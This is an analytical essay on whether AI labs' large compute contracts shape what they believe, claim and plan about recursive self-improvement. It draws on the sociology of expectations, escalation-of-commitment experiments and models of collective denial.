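# Capital commitments and what AI labs believe, claim and do about recursive self-improvement

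## Recursive self-improvement, capital commitments and the ways they could be linked

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. No company has yet built a system that does this on its own, but several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are working towards it. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet, Google's parent company). AI companies have also signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute, the computing capacity they use to train, run and experiment on their models.

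Labs' capital commitments could be linked in several ways to what they believe, claim and do about recursive self-improvement. A lab with large financial obligations has reason to hope for a technology that would cover them, to promote it to investors and to pursue it quickly. Or perhaps people who already expected recursive self-improvement raised the money because of that expectation. Good research results, or competition between labs, may also have encouraged both the forecasts and the spending. At a conference in Berkeley at the start of August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement the core investment logic behind the whole industry's capital spending, according to 鲍's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Sekhon also conceded that AI revenue does not yet support that spending.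 He left open whether expectations of recursive self-improvement drive the spending or the spending drives the expectations.

### Assistance and recursion

AI is already used a lot in AI research, mostly to assist people. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself, to reduce the cost of training the next model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of help from recursive self-improvement, which uses the research process to improve itself. Assistance improves the product but doesn't make the research process more efficient, and because research gets harder as a field matures, people have to keep putting in more effort.

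*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together, and need not involve a program rewriting its own code. On this definition, evidence that AI is doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that a loop exists.

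A real loop can also fade out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a ratio, R, which compares the extra research productivity generated by a small gain in AI research ability with how much harder further progress has become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Suppose AI gets 10% better at research, and this brings another 8% in the next cycle, after allowing for the harder problems, then 6.4%, and so on. The gains add up to about 50% and stop. If the second gain were 12% instead of 8%, and the pattern continued, each gain would be larger than the last. A lab could therefore truthfully report a large speed-up and still be below the threshold. Nobody can currently tell which side a lab is on, because existing evaluations measure parts of the loop without establishing how much AI development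 speeds up because of better AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that growth above the threshold could in principle be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. They add that frictions in finite systems typically flatten such curves long before anything becomes infinite, and that the point where this would happen for AI research is unknown.

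The labs' definitions vary in strictness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and the company says it has not reached that point. It describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, to agents that edited whole files, to agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and finally to "closing the loop". Anthropic sees judgement about which goals to pursue as the remaining gap between current systems and that last step.

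Automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out research tasks with little or no human work, falls short of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two stages of progress towards it. The first is a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI considers that it now has one. The second is an automated AI researcher, planned for March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. For now, people at OpenAI set the priorities, and they stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

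Others use the term much more freely. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the lab's latest gains and quicker releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). His claim makes sense only if the term covers any technique by which AI contributes to later versions of itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found researchers applying "self-improvement" to a model revising its own answer, to training on self-generated data, to agents that rewrite their code and to systems that conduct research. Counting how often executives use the phrase is therefore a poor measure of how much they are claiming, and some of the increase in its use must be relabelling.

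### From Good's machine to a corporate goal

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described the idea of recursive self-improvement at least three times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined builders teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger, more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, estimated what it would cost, and thought it "cheap at the price".

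The usually quoted version of the argument for recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky also quotes, comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would not need to invent anything else. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

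Good was wrong about both dates. He and others made confident, premature forecasts of this technology decades before anyone had large sums invested in it, so an executive's premature forecast is only weak evidence that the company's debts caused it.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the modern term. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast Good's argument as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. The ratio R descends from that question.

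AI companies at first described their ambitions in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work, though companies and contracts define it differently. Genewein and colleagues describe how AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations over about a decade. By 2026 the vocabulary was shifting towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI published two pieces on the subject on 6 September, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that it looked like the company's "new AGI". The second piece, *An Alien Mind* by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), puts building an automated AI researcher, and using it to work on making AI safe, first among the company's three priorities.

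### Why labs buy computing capacity years ahead

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to estimates that Genewein and colleagues collected. Better hardware provides roughly 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year. The rest comes from higher spending, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or nearly ten-thousandfold over ten years. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $10–15 billion a year and that the industry would build perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026. At those rates, the capacity added in 2026 would cost between $100 billion and $225 billion a year.

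Automating research would push demand for compute higher still, because work that a lab now pays salaries for would run on chips. Pachocki calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". If AI systems build their successors, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend on compute and on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. The ambition to automate research therefore gives labs a reason to sign compute contracts, whether or not the contracts also influence the ambition.

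Labs buy compute early because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so they have to guess their future revenue before they sign. Amodei used round numbers to show Patel the danger of guessing too high. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. If it did, and revenue came in at $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Anthropic therefore orders less than the hopeful forecast would justify and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

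Investors cover AI companies' losses until revenue catches up with costs. These companies may take longer to become profitable than Google or Meta did, partly because compute is so expensive, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that a longer wait increases the risk to investors.

A capital commitment is a binding promise to pay for capacity in the future. The supplier can demand the money even if the buyer's expectations prove wrong, and the debt can ruin the buyer. A spending target is weaker, since management can cut it next quarter with little penalty. An announcement may describe a signed contract, an option, a letter of intent, or a sum that depends on financing nobody has arranged. Targets and announcements can still put a company's reputation at stake. Google is spending about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026 and plans to spend more in 2027, according to 鲍. The 2027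 plan is a target, except for whatever Google has already contracted to buy.

### Belief, claims and strategy

If the contracts do exert pressure, they could affect a lab's beliefs, public claims or strategy. Executives and researchers could sincerely come to think recursive self-improvement is nearer or more likely than their evidence warrants, because otherwise they would have to accept that they had signed ruinous contracts. The company could make stronger claims to investors, customers and governments than its own people believe. It could also change where it puts its researchers and chips, and how long it waits before releasing a model.

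What a lab believes, claims and does about recursive self-improvement can differ. A sceptical finance chief can approve an enthusiastic prospectus, and a true believer may keep quiet to avoid alarming regulators. Evidence that capital commitments affect belief therefore has to come from private forecasts, internal documents or what employees do with their own money, rather than from press releases. An effect on claims would appear as a gap between what a lab says publicly and what it says privately. Strategy can also differ from what the people setting it think is wise. Pachocki directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, but says that greatly accelerating AI research, at least in the short term, may not be the right collective choice.

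A lab's strategy may even shift without anyone changing their mind. Amodei illustrated this to Patel with a hypothetical company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It plans to use half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half for research. The company commits to the total in advance, but the actual split depends on demand. If customers want less than expected, the spare capacity goes to research by default, and the company trains stronger models at a loss. When demand is strong, serving customers takes capacity away from research, and a lab with large bills coming due has every reason to let that happen. A commitment could therefore slow the pursuit of recursive self-improvement in one year and speed it up in the next, and it is not obvious which effect is stronger.

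### Explanations that need no pressure

Selection would produce the same association between large contracts and bold beliefs even if the contracts put no pressure on what people believe. People who expect AI to improve with more computation seek money to buy it, investors who share that expectation supply the money, and people who doubt it don't sign such contracts. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's history fits this explanation. He wrote that around 2017, after several projects had improved steadily with scale, the company sought far more compute than it had originally planned. He was writing nine years later and had good reason to remember a consistent story, so documents from the time would be stronger evidence.

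Technical progress could instead cause both the beliefs and the commitments. As models improve, people who see the results raise their forecasts, and the same results make customers and lenders willing to pay for capacity. Pachocki bases his expectation of recursive self-improvement on internal results, which outsiders cannot inspect. He also thinks that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. If so, a contract may change beliefs by supplying the chips needed to produce the evidence. The commitment helps cause these beliefs, but they are still warranted, so they belong under technical progress rather than pressure.

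Competition may also drive both spending on compute and work on recursive self-improvement. When Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much from buying $1 trillion of compute a year when it could buy $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if its competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei agreed that it would gain something but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. OpenAI's Pachocki regards a focus on recursive self-improvement as "the only way to remain at the frontier". Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It doesn't mention creditors in that condition, but neither company would be likely to publish a worry about them.

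The four accounts lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Differences between companies | When commitments shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from commitments | Beliefs, claims or plans shift after signing, especially when payments loom or the lab needs new money | Among labs with similar technology, the one that owes most relative to its income shifts most | Claims and plans relax; beliefs may take longer |
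| Selection | Conviction comes well before the contracts and changes little afterwards | The earliest and firmest believers hold the largest contracts | The same people go on saying the same things with less money |
| Technical progress | Claims and contracts both follow results | The lab with the best results claims most, whatever it owes, and informed outsiders broadly agree | A cut for purely financial reasons leaves claims alone; a cut after poor results comes with weaker claims |
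| Competition | Claims and contracts follow a rival's move | Close rivals converge, whatever their finances | One lab's cut changes little while the others carry on; a joint cut relaxes them all |

If any of the four explanations were true, we would expect the labs with enormous contracts to be talking about recursive self-improvement in 2026, so the fact that they are doesn't favour one explanation over another. The explanations could also all be true at once, so the realistic question is how much each contributes.

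Contract dates are limited evidence because negotiations run for months before a signature. A lab may start making bold claims to win the deal, which would look like selection if judged only by the contract date. Comparisons between companies are also limited because there are so few companies. Shrinking commitments should be the sharpest test, but the reason they shrank matters. A lab that renegotiates because it cannot pay is under more pressure than before, so bolder claims from it at that point would fit the pressure account. The informative case is a lab that has shed its obligations and no longer needs anyone else's money.

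## How promises become obligations: the sociology of expectations

Since the early 1990s, sociologists of technology have studied how a forecast can become an obligation for the people who made it. They use "expectation" to mean a publicly shared statement about a technology's future that guides what people do now, whether or not anyone privately believes it. Most of their cases come from publicly funded science and biotechnology, where researchers need money years before they have anything to sell. Frontier AI labs are in a similar position but need far more money.

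### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people turn promises into requirements at several connected levels. His example of the widest level, a whole culture's faith in technology, was the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Later writers call the process the promise-requirement cycle, which has four steps and then repeats.

The process begins with a promise, which is usually vague at first, so people with different interests can support it. For example, a chip maker can take "AI will do AI research" as a forecast of chip sales, and a safety researcher as a forecast of automated safety work.

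Next, other people accept the promise. Investors, suppliers and rivals can do this without believing it, as long as they plan for the possibility that it will come true and expect others to do the same. Google DeepMind's Sekhon gave a sign of acceptance when he called recursive self-improvement the investment logic behind the whole industry's capital spending, because OpenAI and Anthropic are his company's competitors. Once the promise is accepted, a lab with no plan to automate its research is expected to explain why.

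When sponsors accept a promise, the people who made it get money and what sociologists call a protected space, a period in which sponsors tolerate losses and missing results. A frontier lab has one as long as investors cover its losses and cloud companies build data centres that its current revenue couldn't pay for.

Finally, the promise becomes a requirement. Sponsors want to know what they will get and when, so the promise-makers replace the vague version with specifications and dates. OpenAI's two stages, a research intern and then an automated AI researcher by March 2028, are such specifications, and managers can assign people and chips to them. Sponsors then judge the result. Audétat (2022) points out in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that it can fall well short of the original promise, provided it is convincing enough to win another round of funding. OpenAI both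 wrote the specification for the intern and decided that it had met it, which makes the result less impressive than passing a test set by an investor.

In van Lente's cycle, a scientist who fails to deliver loses credibility and perhaps the next grant. A lab that can't pay its compute supplier may go bankrupt. But the lab can pay with revenue from automated researchers or from ordinary subscriptions and coding tools. A contract therefore makes automated AI research an obligation only if the lab doesn't expect its ordinary products to cover the bill, or if the terms mention technical milestones. This is probably the weakest point in applying the sociology to the labs, and it depends on figures and contract terms that sociologists of expectations haven't examined.

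Audétat also describes two ways the cycle breaks down. Some promises produce results but lose their funding after a round or two because venture capitalists don't find them attractive enough. Others continue to receive money without ever producing the promised breakthrough. Audétat concludes that finance is to some extent "the master of the game", though a promise's popularity in the media matters too. Promise-makers rarely answer for a failure unless someone proves fraud, as prosecutors did with the managers of the blood-testing company Theranos.

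*Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019) suggests how promise-makers put off delivery. When a technology fails, its promoters blame a lack of money, too much legislation or a society that wasn't ready, and nobody examines their credibility. An AI lab would naturally blame a lack of compute. If OpenAI missed its March 2028 target, it could present the failure as a reason to buy more compute. Compute does limit AI research, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was an excuse or a correct diagnosis. Brown (2006) noticed the same flexibility in medicine, where people can cite uncertain results as grounds for either ending or continuing a clinical trial.

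Vague promises don't always attract investment. According to *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, companies in two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery, were reluctant to develop anything concrete and waited for one another, because nobody had specified what customers would want. AI labs haven't waited, perhaps because each lab is its own first customer for automated research and already knows how it would use it. Fear of falling behind a rival would also explain it.

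### Performativity and fictional expectations

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as "performative". A performative statement helps to bring about what it describes, as a registrar's words make a couple married. A forecast does this less directly. Nerlich (2017) explains that portraying the future in a certain way prompts actions, such as investments, that bring that future closer.

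Forecasts of automated AI research could be partly self-fulfilling, because investors who believe them pay for chips that help produce the evidence of progress. A well-funded lab's record of accurate forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

Belief and money are not always enough to make a technology work. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) warn against confusing the way people represent a future with what actually happens. Their case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer convinced many specialists that they could stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Drug companies invested heavily. Researchers then found further immune barriers behind the first one, and the optimism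 collapsed. Recursive self-improvement would meet a comparable barrier if the ratio R stayed below 1, however confident the investors were.

According to the economic sociologist Jens Beckert, people act on such forecasts because investors in a new technology usually lack the information to calculate the odds, so they choose a picture of the future and act as if it were true. He calls these pictures "fictional expectations" because nobody can know yet whether they will turn out to be correct. Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, summarises four effects that Beckert attributes to these expectations. The first is coordination, since people who share a picture of the future can make plans that fit together.

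To build a data centre, the lab, the chip maker, the power company and the lender all have to commit before the revenue exists, and each commitment makes sense only if the others go ahead. A shared story about where AI is going helps them coordinate, but it also hides how much they disagree. A lender who gives automated AI research a 20% chance and an executive who gives it 80% may sign the same contract, so the contract is weak evidence of what either believes.

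### Who is most certain

People's confidence in a technology also depends on how close they are to the work. Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance, called the pattern the "certainty trough". Brown and Michael describe it as a curve of uncertainty against distance from where people produce the knowledge, with a dip in the middle. Those who run the experiments are uncertain because they see what goes wrong. Outsiders and competitors are uncertain too, often for moral, economic or political reasons. The most certain people are those in between, who use the knowledge and have committed themselves to it but didn't produce it.

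Brown and Michael looked for this pattern in interviews with researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives. Nearly everyone agreed that the early hopes for xenotransplantation had been naive, but they disagreed about stem cells, then the newer technology. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation saw no reason to expect equally serious obstacles, because growing human cells was not unnatural in the way that putting a pig's kidney into a person was. A biotechnologist at the Roslin Institute, which had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to face the same obstacles and said that the need to raise money meant "the pressure is to hype". The surgeon was an expert on xenotransplantation but only a hopeful future user of stem cells. These views fit the trough, but a handful of quotations can't establish it.

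Scientists who start companies are as close to the experiments as anyone, yet they make very confident claims. Brown and Michael attribute this to the scientists' two roles. As researchers they know how uncertain the results are, and as entrepreneurs they use those results to attract investment. They can move between the two roles without feeling any contradiction. Brown and Michael add that entrepreneurs gain from an early rise in the share price, while investors and patients suffer most if the technology later fails.

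At a frontier lab, the researchers who train and test models should be on the uncertain near side of the trough. Finance staff, cloud suppliers and many investors should be in the middle, and academic critics and rival companies on the far side. Executives are harder to place because several of them are scientists. Anthropic's Amodei spoke as both when he gave Patel a hopeful revenue forecast and explained why the company doesn't buy all the compute that the forecast would justify. If he had been certain of the forecast, he would have had no reason to buy less.

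Investors may also be less certain than their investments imply. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies and makes most of its profit from a few of them, can sensibly back a lab that it expects to fail. A lender needs more confidence, because it earns only interest however well the lab does and can lose the whole loan if the lab fails. But it needs to be confident only that the lab will repay the loan, which doesn't require believing in recursive self-improvement.

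The trough is hard to test unless someone decides in advance which position each group occupies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A supporter of the trough could explain their doubts by placing them either near the work or outside it. If researchers inside the labs were more confident, the supporter could reclassify them as committed users of their employer's results. Another possible explanation is that they know more, because they see unreleased models. The survey also predates much of the recent work by AI agents.

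MacKenzie's idea is still a useful baseline. It implies that executives will sound surer than researchers even at a lab with no debts, so such a gap at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't by itself show that their contracts had caused it. A gap that widened as the commitments grew would be evidence of pressure.

### Studies of the promise of AGI

Several researchers have recently applied these ideas to AGI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024. *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about ten times as long. In this literature, an "imaginary" is a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording presents certain people as having authority and certain outcomes as natural.

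Barkett finds the same four techniques in both essays. Each author denies being a prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei, for instance, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan and the cure of most mental illness. Both authors also describe AGI as the next stage of human history rather than as something that particular companies chose to fund. They mention risks but never adjust their forecasts to account for them. And they make their companies seem indispensable without discussing competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Barkett argues that the essays' shared structure must come partly from the companies' position, because the two rivals have such different personalities.

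If that is right, something about running a frontier lab encourages bold promises, whoever is in charge. The largest compute contracts can't have been the cause, because the labs signed them after the essays appeared, but the hope of raising money may have contributed. Barkett also concedes that the two men could have imitated each other or responded to the same market pressures. Two essays are too few to distinguish between these explanations. A comparison with leaders of AI organisations that don't need outside capital would have been more informative.

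Barkett's reading is also hard to disprove. Amodei's essay discusses five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments in the physical world and the need for data. Barkett accepts this as a real attempt to set bounds, but also interprets it as a way to make the predictions look carefully derived. He treats Altman's near-silence about risk as a rhetorical choice too. It isn't clear what an executive could write about AGI that wouldn't fit the pattern, other than a much more modest forecast.

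Barkett argues that the essays help to create a new kind of public figure, the steward of humanity's technological future, whose interests they then appear to express. An economist might call the essays ordinary signalling, since talk of inevitability supports the company's valuation and talk of curing diseases keeps regulators friendly. Barkett considers that account incomplete because it takes the companies' interests as given. Disclosure rules might correct misleading advertising, but they would do little about a steward's authority. The argument is plausible, but Barkett acknowledges having no evidence about how readers responded. Authority depends on other people granting it, so the study can show only that the essays were written in a way that might win it.

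Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a wider set of statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters to examine why the excitement has lasted so long. Ordinary hype is brief because people soon find out whether the product works. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at some undefined future time, so almost nothing that happens now can refute it. Belsunces Gonçalves divides the uncertainties that sustain it into those about the technology itself (what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth) and those about its effects, such as on government, the economy and human survival. Venture capital suits this kind of promise because it funds companies that have no profits yet but could grow enormously. The paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure whether vaguer promises raise more money.

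Automated AI research is less suited to deep hype than AGI, because OpenAI has given it a date and a rough description. By April 2028, outsiders should be able to form a view of whether the company succeeded. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that promoters of broadly defined technologies can recover from disappointment by rebranding, while promoters of a narrow product such as insulin cannot. OpenAI made rebranding harder for itself by publishing a dated target. Labs that face large payments might therefore prefer the looser term "recursive self-improvement", which some executives already apply to any use of AI in building later models.

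*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) studies how ChatGPT and similar chatbots became so prominent. It draws on the websites of six chatbots (including archived versions), public statements by 17 well-known figures, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis identifies four elements in the story that circulated. Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge, journalists dwelt on the chatbots' uncanny behaviour, the press portrayed a battle between technology giants, and prominent people spoke of either apocalypse or salvation. The study shows, as Barkett's two essays can't, that executives needed journalists and users to spread the promise.

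Bareis goes further and says that the people who drive hype are not so much lying as indifferent to whether what they say is true. Such indifference would differ from motivated belief, in which a person sincerely comes to believe what is useful to believe. Readers can't tell from public statements whether a speaker is indifferent, has a motivated belief, or has well-founded confidence. The list of 17 makes the problem worse because it includes chief executives with products to sell, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent computer scientists who have spent years warning about AI. It would take a lot of evidence to show that all of these people are indifferent to the truth.

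The AI Now Institute connects promises to capital most directly. It argues that the prospect of AGI has a "market-preserving function", because as long as AGI seems close, investors keep paying for the computing infrastructure that large models need, which favours the few companies that already control it. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve climate change could justify almost any sacrifice today. As a precedent, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent $1 billion in the 1980s. The initiative sought general advances in AI, relied on more computing power, and failed even by its own standards.

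The institute is right that the labs benefit from the belief that AGI is near, but this doesn't show that the benefit produced the belief. A company that had really found a way to build AGI would gain just as much from telling people. The institute also overstates what the labs say when it writes that they constantly describe AGI as months or weeks away. The forecasts it cites include one of about two years and one, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of five to ten years. Those longer forecasts are hard to explain by financial motives alone, since a company that cared only about attracting investment would have little reason to mention a ten-year wait.

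### True and false promises

The promise-requirement cycle fits true and false promises equally well. Audétat's list of technologies that have gone through it includes the Human Genome Project, which delivered its sequence, and xenotransplantation, which at the time had delivered very little. A technology can also turn out to work after its early promises have collapsed. The Roslin biotechnologist told Brown and Michael that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death". Regulators have since approved gene therapies for an inherited form of blindness and for sickle cell disease, and in 2024 surgeons began transplanting gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients. So even if we find the cycle in AI, we can't tell from it whether automated AI research will arrive in 2028, in 2050 or never.

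The approach usually doesn't measure belief either. It relies on public statements and, at best, interviews in which people recall what they used to think. Brown and Michael's respondents may have exaggerated their colleagues' earlier optimism or played down their own. To find out whether a promise had changed anyone's mind, a researcher would need to ask the same people for their private forecasts before and after the money arrived.

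Sociologists of expectations can reply that they never set out to judge whether promises are true. Brown and Michael want to move from "looking into the future to looking at the future", that is, to study how people use forecasts now. Under the principle of symmetry in the sociology of science, researchers should likewise explain accepted and rejected claims in the same way, without assuming that claims are accepted because they are true or rejected because they are false. This reply works well for van Lente and for Borup and colleagues, but less well for those who write about hype. Bareis's definition of hype includes the word "implausible", and Belsunces Gonçalves defines deep hype as a form of overpromising. Both have already judged the promise and would need technical evidence about AI to justify that judgement.

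A well-chosen comparison can reveal more than a close reading of what promoters say. Audétat recounts a study by Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity, in which materials carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold, between 1987 and 1989. Newspapers in Switzerland, where the discovery was made at an IBM laboratory, and in Germany and Austria concentrated on technical details and speculated much less about applications. American newspapers promoted technological dreams, and American universities knew that their public money depended on broad public support. Felt's comparison can test the pressure account because the state of the science was roughly the same across the countries while the need for money varied. But competition could also explain the difference, because the American press also presented superconductivity as a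 race against Japan.

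## How a commitment can change beliefs, claims and plans: economics and psychology

Sociologists of expectations describe how a promise binds the people who made it, but say less about what happens inside a company after it signs a contract. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, some of which require people to deceive themselves. Others would work just as well on managers who reason dispassionately and never change their forecasts.

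### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because of what has already gone into it. The best-known experiment on it is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial executive at a fictional company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students chose which division would get $10 million, while others learned that an earlier executive had already chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining and the other had done the opposite. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

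Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. In each of the other groups, the division chosen first got less than $10 million. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that people who have caused a loss invest more because stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with 400 people online. People who had chosen a division themselves gave it $8.4 million when it was failing and $11.5 million when it was doing well, while people who had inherited the choice gave $7.0 million and $9.0 million. But successful divisions received more than failing ones, the reverse of Staw's result, and responsibility for the choice made no more difference after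 bad news than after good. So people seem to favour their own choices in general, not especially when those choices are failing.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did not replicate the original result. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. The study omitted one step of the original experiment, in which the students responsible for the first choice had to justify it in writing. This could matter if self-justification causes escalation. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had tested only the group expected to escalate most and saw no escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and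 one mixed result from 2022.

The wider literature supports Staw more. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), found that people responsible for the original decision escalated more on average. But pooling experiments doesn't remove the weaknesses they share, and according to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, most used hypothetical scenarios and almost none tested responsibility when the decision had real consequences.

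Even if the effect is robust, it would apply to frontier labs only in some circumstances. The students in Staw's experiment invested more after bad news, but an executive whose revenue grows after signing for compute has nothing to justify. The experiments also measured how much money people committed, not what they believed, and a person can invest more in a project while privately doubting it. The theory would be easiest to test at a lab that was struggling to pay its bills and had just replaced its chief executive. If self-justification was keeping the lab's plans in place, the new chief executive should be more willing to cut them.

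### Collective denial

Other experiments show more directly that stakes can change what people believe. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes one in which Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still depended on whether they would gain from a high or low price. In two other studies, people who learned how they ranked on intelligence or looks took good news into account more fully than bad news.

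Bénabou models how such denial spreads through a group. Several people work on a joint project and all see the same news about it, which is good with probability q and otherwise bad. Each then decides whether to carry on. Carrying on is worth G after good news and B after bad news. A share, a, of each person's result depends on their own decision, and the rest, 1 − a, depends on what their colleagues do. People also enjoy being hopeful while they wait for the result. After bad news they can accept it and stop, or play it down, which feels better but leads them to carry on when stopping would be better for them.

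If B is negative, meaning that the group loses when people carry on after bad news, one member's denial makes the others' denial more likely. Each colleague who ignores the warning makes the true outlook worse, and so more painful to face. If B is positive, colleagues who carry on improve everyone's prospects, which makes the bad news easier to accept and denial by the others less likely. People in the model don't copy or learn from each other, because they all have the same information from the start.

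Under the following condition, the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(G − B) < (1 − a)(−B)

The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to believe that the project is a good one, and the right side is the harm that colleagues' denial does. If good news has an 80% chance, G is 1 and B is −1, the left side is 0.4. When 70% of each person's result depends on colleagues, the right side is 0.7 and both outcomes are possible. When only 30% does, the right side is 0.3 and only one outcome is possible. Meeting the condition isn't enough, because people who care very little about hope will face the facts whatever their colleagues do, and people who care a great deal will always deny them.

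Debt can push a group from the self-limiting case into the contagious one. Suppose a project returns $0.60 for each dollar invested if the news is bad. Its owners borrow two dollars for each dollar of their own and must repay $1.10 for each dollar borrowed. They then lose 50 cents on every borrowed dollar, and B falls from 0.6 to −0.4. A compute contract has much the same effect, because the buyer owes a fixed amount even if its revenue falls.

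However, more debt doesn't always lead to more denial, because making the bad outcome worse also increases the loss from carrying on by mistake. Bénabou finds that sufficiently bad news can shock people out of denial when their results depend mostly on their own decisions, but can push a realistic group into denial when its members' results depend heavily on one another's decisions. He therefore expects denial mainly where people have invested heavily in a project and can't easily leave. AI researchers often own shares in their employer, which ties them to it, but they can also leave for a rival more easily than most employees.

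The model can also help us look for motivated belief. People who always play down bad news, and know that they do, end up about as optimistic as they were before the news arrived. If a lab's staff were in denial, we should expect their forecasts to change little after a disappointing training run or a missed target, but to change readily after a success. We shouldn't expect their forecasts to jump on the day the lab signed a contract.

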